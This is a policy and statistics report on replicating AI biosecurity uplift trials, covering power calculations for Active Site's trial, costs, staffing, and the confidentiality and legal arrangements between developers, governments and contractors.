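In 1999, John Crabbe and colleagues compared the behaviour of eight strains of mice in three laboratories, with closely matched housing and procedures. The laboratories still got conflicting results about how the strains differed, apparently because small differences in the surroundings affected some strains more than others. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, list noise, odours, gut microbes and staff among the differences between laboratories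 that nobody can fully match.

They argue that strict standardization can make results harder to reproduce. If an animal's response to a drug depends on its surroundings, a study that keeps the surroundings uniform measures the effect precisely for those surroundings. The result can be correct and still fail to predict what a laboratory with different surroundings will find.

They simulated studies using data from 50 experiments on cooling as a treatment for stroke in rodents, and treated the average across all 50 as the true effect. With 24 animals in one laboratory, the 95 percent confidence interval contained the true effect only 48 percent of the time. Spreading the same number of animals over two laboratories raised this to 73 percent, and spreading them over four raised it to 87 percent. Adding animals to a single laboratory made the interval contain the true effect less often, because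 it narrowed around the wrong value. They found the same benefit from extra laboratories for twelve other treatments.

Splitting very small studies across laboratories made them more likely to miss real effects. With only 12 animals in total, moving from one laboratory to three raised the share of real effects missed from 30 to 36 percent. Voelkl and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a study when it would have at least 80 percent power in a single laboratory. Most uplift trials have much less power than that to detect the effects they might plausibly find.

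The simulation also overstates what a second site alone would achieve. Its "laboratories" were separate published experiments, which often differed in their animals and procedures as well as their location. Part of the improvement came from mixing designs, so the result supports using new designs at least as much as running one protocol at more sites.

A test with real animals was less encouraging. Some researchers had suspected that the people handling the mice caused the differences between Crabbe's laboratories. Von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022), in *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, compared two strains of mice in three laboratories, each using one design with a single experimenter and another with three. The laboratories' results agreed no better when three experimenters shared the work. Experimenters introduced less variation than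 laboratories did, and for most measures the largest share of the variation came from neither.

Varying conditions can still help when the varied factor has a larger effect on the results. *The Snark was a Boojum - reloaded*, a 2015 review, describes earlier work in which deliberately varied rearing conditions gave more stable results and fewer false positives. In uplift trials, rotating the staff who supervise the room is probably a poor use of effort, because the results are likely to depend more on participants' experience with AI, task difficulty and the time limit.

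An uplift trial has the same weakness as the mouse studies if it recruits students from one city, gives them the same short course in chatbots and blocks the same websites, although its participants naturally vary a lot, unlike inbred mice. With enough participants, the organizers could instead recruit both beginners and experienced AI users and estimate the uplift for each group.

### Second teams with the same data and code

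Economics and political science are good places to study reanalysis because many journals require authors to share their data and code. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), by Abel Brodeur and colleagues, covered 110 papers from leading journals. When second teams reran the original code, more than 85 percent of the papers' results came out the same. But the teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, not counting trivial problems such as missing software packages. About 70 percent of the reasonable alternative analyses they tried still supported the original result.

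A later experiment shows more clearly that reproducing a number is different from checking it. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research*, gave each of 103 small teams a published study, its data and code, and seven hours to work on it. Some of the studies contained errors that the organizers already knew about. Of the 33 teams without AI, 31 reproduced the chosen results, and the 33 teams found an average of 1.7 major errors each.

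The success rate is inflated because the organizers had chosen results they could reproduce themselves. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced results almost as often but found only 0.74 major errors on average. Teams that left the work to ChatGPT reproduced the results 37 percent of the time and found an average of 0.23 major errors. These figures come from 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to what current AI could do with an uplift dataset.

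This evidence applies to uplift trials more directly than most of the other evidence here, because a reanalyst's work is similar in any field. To find errors like the one in Active Site's cloning data, a second team needs at least a sample of the raw records and the code that turned them into outcomes. Those records are often public or easy to anonymize in economics, but in a planning trial they may contain the material the organizers want to keep secret.

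Analysts also disagree when nobody has made a mistake. The median H of 4.08 for analysis comes from projects in which many analysts tested the same hypothesis on the same data. This median is uncertain because it depends on five estimates, the largest of which falls from 12.69 to 2.72 without two outliers. Holzmeister and colleagues also note a criticism that such projects exaggerate disagreement by giving analysts an ambiguous question. Analysts have much less room to disagree in a trial with a fixed pass mark and an endpoint chosen in advance than in a planning trial with dozens of expert scores.

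### Exact reruns against new designs

None of these projects directly compared exact reruns with new designs to see which caught more errors. The designs in the competition experiment produced different results, but Huber and colleagues had no independent way to know which were right. Some of the differences were probably not errors, because the effects of competition may vary by situation.

The evidence supports using exact reruns to catch flukes and several new designs to test whether a result is general. Sites that follow the same protocol usually get similar results, so one well-powered exact rerun should expose most flukes, and a fifth or sixth would add little. Different designs produce conflicting results so often that a single new one cannot settle much. Two competent teams using different designs should roughly expect to get different answers.

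Several designs are affordable when each participant costs little to recruit and test. Huber and colleagues recruited participants through an online platform, while Active Site needed eight weeks and a laboratory to test 153 people. The large psychology projects could also share their materials freely among dozens of teams, but developers and government institutes cannot share attack scenarios or unreleased models as freely.

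An uplift programme might therefore be able to run only three designs, rather than 45. Three designs are better than one for estimating the average effect, but they provide very little information about how much the results depend on design. Even if each study had no sampling error, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true spread between designs would run from about half the observed spread to six times the observed spread.

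## Sample size, cost and time

How many designs a programme can afford depends partly on how many people each trial needs. The required sample size is easy to get wrong, as Active Site's trial shows.

### How a planned trial came up short

Hong and colleagues aimed for 90 percent statistical power. They assumed that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. On those figures, about 75 people per group would be enough.

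They calculated these rates from an estimate for each task. Without AI, they expected 53 percent of people to succeed at cell culture, 58.5 percent at cloning and 42 percent at virus production. The cell culture estimate was close to the actual 55 percent, but only 18 percent succeeded at cloning and 12 percent at virus production. Finishing required success at all three tasks, so the errors compounded, and just 6.6 percent of the control group finished.

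Outside subject experts and superforecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. If they had been right, a trial of this size would still have had about 76 percent power.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the base rate they observed, their trial had about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73 percent to detect an odds ratio of 3. Those ratios correspond to success rates with AI of about 12 and 17 percent. The usual formula gives slightly lower power, about 33 and 67 percent, and Fisher's exact test, which they used, is more conservative still. The trial was therefore more likely to miss a near-doubling of the success rate than to detect it.

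Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies. In a pilot of thirty novices without AI, five or six would have finished at the expected rate and about two at the actual rate, and that gap would have been a useful warning. But the pilot would have had to last the full eight weeks, because a shorter one could not have distinguished slow participants from those who would never finish.

### How many people a trial needs

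*Statistical primer*, an introduction to sample-size calculations, gives a standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.842 to 80 percent power. To detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial needs:

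n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.099 × 0.901) + 0.842 × √(0.0616 + 0.1146)]² ÷ 0.066² = (0.828 + 0.353)² ÷ 0.00436 ≈ 320

That is 640 people in total, more than four times as many as Active Site had. Fisher's exact test would require about 350 per group.

| Effect to detect | Without AI | With AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold rise | 6.6% | 33.0% | 35 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 69 |
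| Rise of 15 percentage points | 6.6% | 21.6% | 83 |
| Cell-culture difference actually seen | 55.3% | 68.8% | 202 |
| Doubling | 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| Rise by a factor of 1.32 | 6.6% | 8.7% | 2,490 |

The factor of 1.32 is the estimate for the core tasks from Active Site's pooled statistical model. If that is the true effect, a trial would need nearly 5,000 novices to confirm it by counting finishers, so nobody is likely to confirm it that way.

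The formula also gives Active Site's 75 per group, but only with a one-sided test, which can detect a benefit from AI but not a harm. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* explains that a one-sided test uses a smaller z-value than a two-sided test (1.645 instead of 1.96 at the 5 percent level). With a two-sided test, the same plan would have needed 92 per group. Two teams that both promise "90 percent power at the 5 percent level" may therefore plan trials of quite different sizes.

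Whether a trial is too small depends on which effects matter. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of Active Site's trial found fivefold uplift. The original trial was easily large enough to detect a fivefold effect, and its confidence interval rules one out, with an upper end of 2.62. The interval doesn't rule out a doubling, so a government that would act on a doubling learned much less from the trial.

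Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, doubt that power calculations suit this kind of research. Their rule of thumb sets the minimum size of the AI group at one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up on AI after a failure. For a dedicated attacker with a 1 percent chance of giving up, the group should have at least 100 people, which gives some chance of seeing a kind of success that happens 1 percent of the time. There is still a 37 percent chance of seeing none, and reducing that to 5 percent would take about 300 people. The rule may help researchers find out whether such a success is possible, but it doesn't give the size of the control group needed to measure uplift.

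### Two identical trials that disagree

Suppose AI doubles the odds of finishing, and two teams run identical trials with 36 percent power. Both teams will find a significant effect 13 percent of the time (0.36 × 0.36), and neither will 41 percent of the time (0.64 × 0.64). In the remaining 46 percent of cases, only one team will find a significant effect. This would look like a failed replication, even though both teams measured the same effect in the same way. At 80 percent power, the teams would still disagree 32 percent of the time.

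*The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, a critique of significance thresholds, points out that when two studies have exactly the same estimate, the larger one can be statistically significant while the smaller one is not.

Agreement can mislead too, because two small trials can both miss a real effect. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) re-examined 15 effects that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology had treated as null results. Eleven of the 15 had replicated by the project's simplest criterion, that neither the original study nor the replication found a significant effect. But both studies showed that any effect was small in only four cases, even with a generous definition of "small". In most of the other cases, both studies were inconclusive.

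### Better tests of a replication

In a hypothetical rerun of Active Site's trial, 13 of 77 people finish with AI and 5 of 76 finish without it. The risk ratio is 2.6, and a one-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04. The original trial found no significant uplift and had a risk ratio of 0.79, so the two results appear to contradict each other.

A direct comparison divides the gap between the two results, on a logarithmic scale, by their combined standard error:

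z = (ln 2.57 − ln 0.79) ÷ √(0.65² + 0.50²) = 1.18 ÷ 0.82 = 1.4

If the true effect were the same in both trials, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15 percent of the time, so the results are compatible. If the control group again had five finishers, the AI group would need at least 20 for the two trials to differ significantly.

A bigger rerun would not fully solve this problem. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined the usual tests under conditions typical of a project that repeated 274 social science findings. They conclude that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to tell whether a result replicated. When the original had only 97 participants, comparing the two studies usually missed real differences, even if the replication had 10,000. A rerun of the Active Site trial with unlimited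 participants would contradict the original only if it found a ratio above about 2.6, the top of the original confidence interval. It is therefore usually more useful to ask what the two trials show together.

**Equivalence tests** can provide evidence that an effect is too small to matter. The teams first choose the smallest effect they care about, then check whether the 90 percent confidence interval excludes it. A full equivalence test also has a lower limit, but only the upper one matters for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Active Site's 90 percent interval for the core tasks runs from about 0.27 to 2.3, so the trial passes if the limit is fivefold uplift but is inconclusive if the limit is a doubling.

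Pawel and colleagues want researchers to set the limit before they see any data, because the choice can decide the verdict. The limit also affects the sample size, and therefore the cost. If AI made no difference and 6.6 percent of each group finished, a trial would need about 360 people per group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a doubling. Ruling out a 1.5-fold rise would take more than 1,000 per group. A developer trying to show that its model is harmless can therefore expect to need a larger trial than a developer looking for a big effect.

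A **Bayes factor** is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Suppose one hypothesis is that AI has no effect, and the other is that it roughly doubles success, with a true ratio probably between 1 and 4. Using the formula that Pawel and colleagues give, Active Site's finisher counts are about 2.3 times as probable under no effect as under doubling. The invented rerun favours doubling by about 4.4 to 1. Together, the two trials favour doubling by only 1.6 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Researchers conventionally call evidence substantial only when the ratio is at least 3 to 1.

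A Bayes factor can distinguish evidence for no effect from a lack of evidence, which a non-significant p-value cannot do. But it depends on the expected effect size, so the same data would give a different result if the expected uplift were fivefold instead of twofold. The two teams should agree on the hypotheses first, or show how the result changes under several.

### Pooling the participants

The teams can also combine their data, which gives a much better summary than saying that one trial found uplift and one didn't. Across Active Site's trial and the invented rerun, 17 of 154 participants finished with AI and 10 of 152 finished without it. The pooled ratio is 1.7, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.8 to 3.6.

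Pooling trials can reveal an effect that is not significant in any one of them. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, gives the example of five studies that each have a nonsignificant p-value of 0.10 but a combined p-value of 0.01. If AI doubles the odds of finishing, four trials of Active Site's size have less than a 2 percent chance of all being significant, but they would have nearly 80 percent power if pooled.

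With individual records rather than published totals, analysts can apply the same pass marks and exclusions to every trial. They can also adjust for characteristics that predict success, as reasoning scores did for cell culture in Active Site's control group. In research on head injuries, such adjustment could cut the required sample by around 25 percent, according to *The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials*, although that estimate relied on seven strong predictors. Analysts should still compare people with and without AI within each trial before combining the results. Otherwise, a trial with an easy task and an unusually large AI group could make AI appear to help when it didn't.

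Selecting studies by their results can bias the pooled estimate. Of the 225 original social science effects that van Aert and colleagues used as their model, 216 were statistically significant, partly because researchers tend to publish and repeat significant findings. Van Aert and colleagues therefore recommend methods that correct for an exaggerated original result. Uplift trials may need the opposite correction, because the original estimates will tend to be too low if second teams mainly check trials in which a developer found no uplift.

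### Counting partial progress

An endpoint that counts only finishers discards most of the data on what participants did. A participant who fails at the last step of cloning gets the same score as one who never starts. An ordinal endpoint records how far each person got.

An ordinal outcome can greatly reduce the number of participants a trial needs. In a big trial of a head-injury treatment, a yes-or-no version of the outcome showed no significant effect, but an ordinal version of the same data showed a highly significant one. The ordinal version yielded as much information as a yes-or-no trial with 2 to 2.5 times as many patients. *Ordinal outcome analysis improves the detection of between-hospital differences in outcome* cites earlier studies that found smaller reductions in sample size, of up to 40 percent. If uplift trials benefited as much, the 320 people per group needed to detect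 a doubling would fall to between about 130 and 190.

These savings depend on the treatment improving results across the whole scale. *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes* describes a stroke trial in which treated patients had more good outcomes and also more bad ones, so no single shift described the effect. Active Site's cloning task has a milder version of this problem, since the AI group was ahead at every step except the last. This counts as help from AI in an ordinal analysis, but someone worried about finished products might reasonably count it as no help.

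Partial progress also has to be coded correctly. If Active Site's primary endpoint had been ordinal, the coding mistake that Rodriguez and colleagues found in its cloning data would have affected the main result. I would keep completion as the primary endpoint and make partial progress a secondary endpoint, chosen in advance.

Romero-Severson and colleagues propose dividing the trial into segments and letting participants attempt each one even if they failed the one before. Every participant would then provide data on every segment, including the late ones that few people reached at Active Site. The drawback is that earlier mistakes would not affect later segments, as they would for a real novice.

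### What the Active Site trial cost

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped run it. That is about $12,400 per participant. METR compares this with two written biology benchmarks, which cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A benchmark is cheap to rerun on a new model, but METR points out that models now tend to beat experts on most new benchmarks within months.

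Staff are harder to find than money. Four people gave the trial their full attention for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit 153 people and then run a laboratory five days a week. METR thinks a second trial could be faster because the team has learned a lot, but it considers people with excellent operational skills the main bottleneck. It recommends pooling efforts to build dedicated teams. METR has some interest in making this argument because its account also advertises jobs at Active Site, but the staffing figures support the argument.

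Most of the cost was fixed, and METR says that adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are there. That is true if every participant can use all the models, as at Active Site. But to measure each model's uplift separately, the organizers would need a separate group for each model, and splitting 153 people into three groups would leave 51 in each. The laboratory might cost the same, but the trial would have much less statistical power.

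### Trials every six months

A developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR counted four new frontier models released during the trial. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, by which time the models tested were well behind the frontier.

METR therefore proposes a regular series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, alongside the quick tests that developers run on every model. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. Each trial would show whether the quick tests still predicted what people could do in a laboratory. If the evidence had to be always current, a continuous trial could keep recruiting participants as new models came out.

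Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest running one or more large trials, possibly through a consortium, to find exactly where AI helps, then turning those points into tests that developers could run on any model.

Two trials a year would cost about $3.8 million at Active Site's prices and occupy at least eight people at its pace. If analysis and writing again took six months, each trial's results would appear just as the next trial was ending. Sharing a short preliminary result with developers and governments would help more than shortening the trial by a week or two.

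The plan also assumes that a developer can correct a mistake after release. If a trial later finds high uplift, a company can strengthen the filters on a model it hosts, but not on copies that people have already downloaded. METR accepts that its proposal does not cover downloadable models, or cases where even a few months of extra risk would be intolerable. It also wants developers to have safeguards tested and ready before a trial shows they are needed.

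A continuous trial could use one control group for several models, because people without AI do not need to repeat the tasks for each new model. However, the trial should keep adding people to the control group throughout. If the whole control group took part in January and another group used a new model in September, a difference between their results could come from changes in recruitment, staff or the internet.

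### What one budget buys

Suppose several organizations have $5.7 million between them, about three times what Active Site spent. METR doesn't separate fixed and variable costs, so these prices are only illustrative. A new design costs $1.2 million to set up, and each participant costs $4,500, so a trial with 150 people would cost about $1.9 million. A rerun costs $0.6 million to set up because the protocol already exists. A second or third design that shares a core task and recruitment system with the first costs $0.9 million to set up.

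The money would then buy one trial with 1,000 people, four runs of one design with 150 people each, or three designs with 200 people each. The table assumes AI doubles the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Its last two rows give the standard error of the combined estimate on a logarithmic scale, including chance and design error.

| | One large trial | Four runs of one design | Three designs with a shared core |
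|---|---|---|---|
| People in total | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Power of each trial | 94% | 27% | 35% |
| Power when pooled | 94% | 77% | 77% |
| Error if design errors are large (0.4) | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Error if design errors are small (0.2) | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The large trial is the best way to find out whether this design detects a doubling. For the overall estimate, the two options are equally accurate when the typical design error is about 0.2, and three designs are more accurate when it is larger, despite having 400 fewer participants. The calculation assumes that the three designs have unrelated errors, so it somewhat overstates their accuracy.

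The four runs are the least accurate in both cases. They would still be useful if the main concern were that the first team had carried out the study badly, although one rerun would largely address that concern.

The three designs are more useful together because they share a core. If participants in all three trials did a cell-culture task and the success rates matched Active Site's, each trial alone would have a 50 percent chance of detecting the difference, and the three together would have a 93 percent chance. The teams could also compare their results on that task before debating the tasks they didn't share.

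A factorial design, in which organizers randomly assign two treatments to the same participants, could get more information from the same budget. For example, half of each group might get a day of hands-on instruction. The trial could then estimate the effects of both AI and instruction, and give some indication of whether AI helps more once people have basic manual skills. Detecting that interaction reliably would take many more participants than detecting either effect alone.

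Limits on time and staff may rule out the option that otherwise looks best. Active Site tested 153 people in the laboratory, in two shifts a day for eight weeks. Unless the organizers opened more laboratories, testing 1,000 people at that rate would take about a year, and the models would change repeatedly in that time. The organizers could run three designs at the same time, but at Active Site's staffing level they would need a dozen skilled people for a year. If they could find only eight, two designs with a shared core would be a sensible start, and they could spend the remaining money on more participants.

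## Confidentiality agreements between developers, governments and contractors

A second team with enough money and staff still needs the first team's documents and data, and the model that team tested. Laws or contracts restrict access to nearly all of these, though some restrictions are much easier to deal with than others.

### What a second team would need

| Item | Main legal barriers | What could lift them |
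|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Trade secrets, and classification if the scenario draws on intelligence | A confidentiality agreement, plus cleared staff for any classified part |
| Task materials | A contractor's nondisclosure terms | Written permission from everyone who owns a part |
| Grading guide | The same terms, and classification if it describes a real threat | Reading it on the owner's premises |
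| Transcripts and notebooks | Participants' consent, and trade secrets in the model's answers | A consent form that allows outside review |
| Raw results | Participants' consent | Codes in place of names |
| Model version | Trade secrets, and competition law if the second team works for a rival | Secure access to a frozen copy |

Trade secret law generally protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that sent its protocol to another team without a confidentiality agreement could lose that protection.

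A developer may not own everything it paid for. The contractor that wrote a scoring guide may have reused parts of one it wrote for another client, and the contractor's terms may forbid the developer from sharing the guide. Similarly, Active Site's participants used products from three companies, so anyone who wants the complete transcripts may need permission from all three. These permissions are easier to get before a trial, when everyone is already negotiating, than after a result that embarrasses one of the parties.

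Participants consent to particular uses of their data. If the consent form promised that only the original researchers would read the transcripts, the organizers would have to ask participants again before sharing them with a second team. If 85 percent of Active Site's 153 participants agreed, the second team would have 130 records, and its sample would be biased if people who did badly were more likely to refuse. An extra sentence in the original form allowing other research teams to read the transcripts would avoid this. Consent need not be a serious obstacle, since SecureBio and RAND worked from Active Site's notebooks and transcripts.

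A private contract cannot override classification. Readers still need a security clearance and an official reason to see classified material, and an institute in another country also needs its government's agreement. Organizers can limit the problem by putting the classified part, such as the intelligence behind a scenario, in a separate annex. A second team could then repeat most of the trial without the annex, but could not judge whether the scenario was realistic.

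Competition law limits what competing developers may tell each other. The abilities and release date of an unannounced model are commercially sensitive, and a regulator might suspect collusion if two developers agreed to delay a release after a bad result. These risks are manageable, as OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models. A second team from outside the industry would avoid most of these risks by reporting to each developer only on its own model.

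### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped pay for Active Site's trial, has suggested who should see which information from biological safety tests, including uplift trials. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts this information into three tiers.

Tier 1 is public and includes the research question, a profile of the participants, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations, such as low statistical power. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which may include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers, important vendors and third-party facilitators. Tier 3 is restricted to the developer and others directly responsible for managing the risk, such as a government agency.

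Detailed methods and analysis are in Tier 2. For uplift studies, the Frontier Model Forum recommends sharing methods only within trusted networks or keeping them private. Private datasets are in Tier 3, which restricts them to developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision. A footnote relaxes this slightly by suggesting that evaluators might share proprietary test datasets through trusted networks such as the Forum.

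The tiers do not explicitly list transcripts or participants' records, but these would probably count as private datasets. If so, a second team in a trusted network might get the protocol and the first team's analysis without the underlying data. It could then repeat the study exactly but could not reanalyze the original data, which would be much cheaper. For replication, it would make more sense to put coded records, without names or hazardous passages, in Tier 2 with the protocol.

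The right tier can also depend on the result. The Forum marks several categories as result-dependent, including the models tested, the method of analysis and the main findings. If a model is found to have crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. But some experts want more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less hazardous.

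Reporting reassuring trials in full but worrying ones in only a sentence or two is a sensible way to limit hazards, but it could distort the public record. Anyone who pooled the published numbers would tend to underestimate uplift. A trusted network could correct for this by keeping a complete list of trials and their results.

The Forum suggests sharing information about specific weaknesses in a model more widely once the developer has fixed them or after a set time, such as 12 months. A time limit would also suit the commercially sensitive parts of a trial, since the model is usually out of date within a year. An attack scenario may stay dangerous for much longer, so a time limit would not suit it.

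### The agreement of March 2025

The tiers are recommendations, but the Forum's members also signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories: weaknesses in models, such as ways around safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", which include abilities related to biological weapons.

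The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety and security. These include informing model evaluations, such as automated benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and safety research that makes independent evaluations possible.

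The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop datasets for testing how models handle biology and cybersecurity questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Of these items, the datasets are the most similar to the materials of an uplift trial. They show that rivals can jointly develop sensitive tests with legal protection for their intellectual property and safeguards against breaking competition law.

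None of these descriptions mentions uplift trials or their protocols. A finding that a model doubled novices' success at a laboratory task would fall under capabilities of concern. The protocol behind the finding is less clearly covered, although a company wanting to share it could argue that the other members needed it to interpret the finding. Because the agreement is voluntary, a company could also keep its protocol secret.

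A bigger limitation is that the agreement covers only members. Active Site, RAND, SecureBio, Scale AI and all government institutes are outside it, although they are among the most plausible second teams. The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other AI companies, and to build separate channels with governments where needed. Until then, an outside team would need its own contract with each developer.

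The public also has little evidence of how well the agreement works. The Frontier Model Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" in its first year but does not say how many or give an example outsiders could check.

### Testing agreements with the US government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

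These agreements already solve several problems a second team would face. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none, testing can take place in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. In principle, one agency could therefore repeat another's trial without negotiating with the developer from scratch. However, NIST describes the agreements only in outline and does not mention uplift trials or any right for one team to check another's results.

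Outsiders now learn very little from this work. The center, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

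The money would help it. A single trial at Active Site's price would use nearly a fifth of its $10 million annual budget, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The center has one published example of joint work with a contractor. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the center and Scale AI developed under a cooperative research agreement. The government chose the subject, experts wrote the questions, and Scale tested about 30 models. The partners kept the data private so that developers could not train their models on it. They announced the partnership in February 2025 and the benchmark 20 months later, in October 2026.

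DualChem tests models rather than the people who use them, so it cannot measure uplift as a trial does. But its arrangement lets a contractor and a government body design a test together and keep it secret, which would suit a shared task for uplift trials. It is less useful as a precedent for replication because the contractor and the government body worked as one team. A replication agreement would need to keep the teams apart until each had its own result.

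### Britain and the international network

The UK's AI Security Institute works with developers on a voluntary basis. It has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). That weakness became obvious in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from the institute until US agencies had tested them. The companies had released these models to the public on 22 September.

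The institute regained access after 17 days. A delay of that length would hardly affect a rerun that takes a year, but it can prevent any check before release. An agreement between a developer and a foreign institute should therefore specify what happens if the developer's own government intervenes.

Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how the British and American institutes both tested the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems in 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, its part in this work aims to inform governments about risks and help the companies improve their security. Teams from two governments can evidently work on the same company's products. But a developer can easily confirm a weakness in a safeguard by trying the same attack. There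 is no such quick test for an estimate of uplift, so a second team needs much more of the first team's material to check it.

Google DeepMind's arrangement with Britain comes closer to what a second team would want. Google DeepMind (2025) promises the institute access to proprietary models, data and ideas, along with joint reports, and its listed research areas include ways to monitor a model's reasoning. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), a companion document from Britain's technology ministry, describes itself as an outline of shared intent, which is weaker than a contractual duty to hand over a trial's records.

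Agreements between governments are mostly at an early stage. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) commits Australia and the UK to the aim of sharing information on AI risks and good testing practice. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) goes a little further, with plans to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Staff exchanges could help with replication because a visiting researcher can read a protocol in the host's building, so the host doesn't have to send it abroad.

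Ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union, also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which grew out of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers tests that software can run and grade. It explicitly excludes human uplift studies and refers readers to RAND for advice on them.

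One of its rules would still work for uplift trials. Evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but they may vary how they prompt each model when the aim is to find out the most it can do. In an uplift trial, two teams could share a scoring guide but each train participants in its own way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several of the network's institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free software for automated testing. One institute can therefore rerun another's test largely by running the same code, but nobody has yet created an equivalent for uplift trials.

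### What state laws require

All these arrangements depend on the developer's willingness to take part. State laws have begun to impose some duties, but none requires anyone to repeat an uplift trial.

California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but neither requires them to hire an auditor. Illinois became the first state to require an auditor when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins that compares the three laws.

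From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to hire an independent auditor each year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training a model with less computing power does not bring a company under this requirement, however capable the model is. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and reporting. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings.

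The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement, read the materials on the developer's premises, and take no notes or copies. Those conditions might be tolerable for checking whether a company followed its own procedures, but they would make a reanalysis like SecureBio and RAND's almost impossible, because it would mean recoding dozens of notebooks from memory.

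An audit might nonetheless cover an uplift trial. The same part of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a developer reported that a trial had found no uplift, an auditor could reasonably ask to check whether the data supported the claim. But the law does not require the auditor to know any biology or to judge whether the trial was well designed. An audit could therefore confirm that a developer had run the trial it promised, even if the trial had too few participants to detect a doubling of the success rate.

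The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. So a developer that wants to know whether its model adds to that risk needs something like the usual control group, which can use only the internet. Preferably, the group's search results should not include AI summaries.

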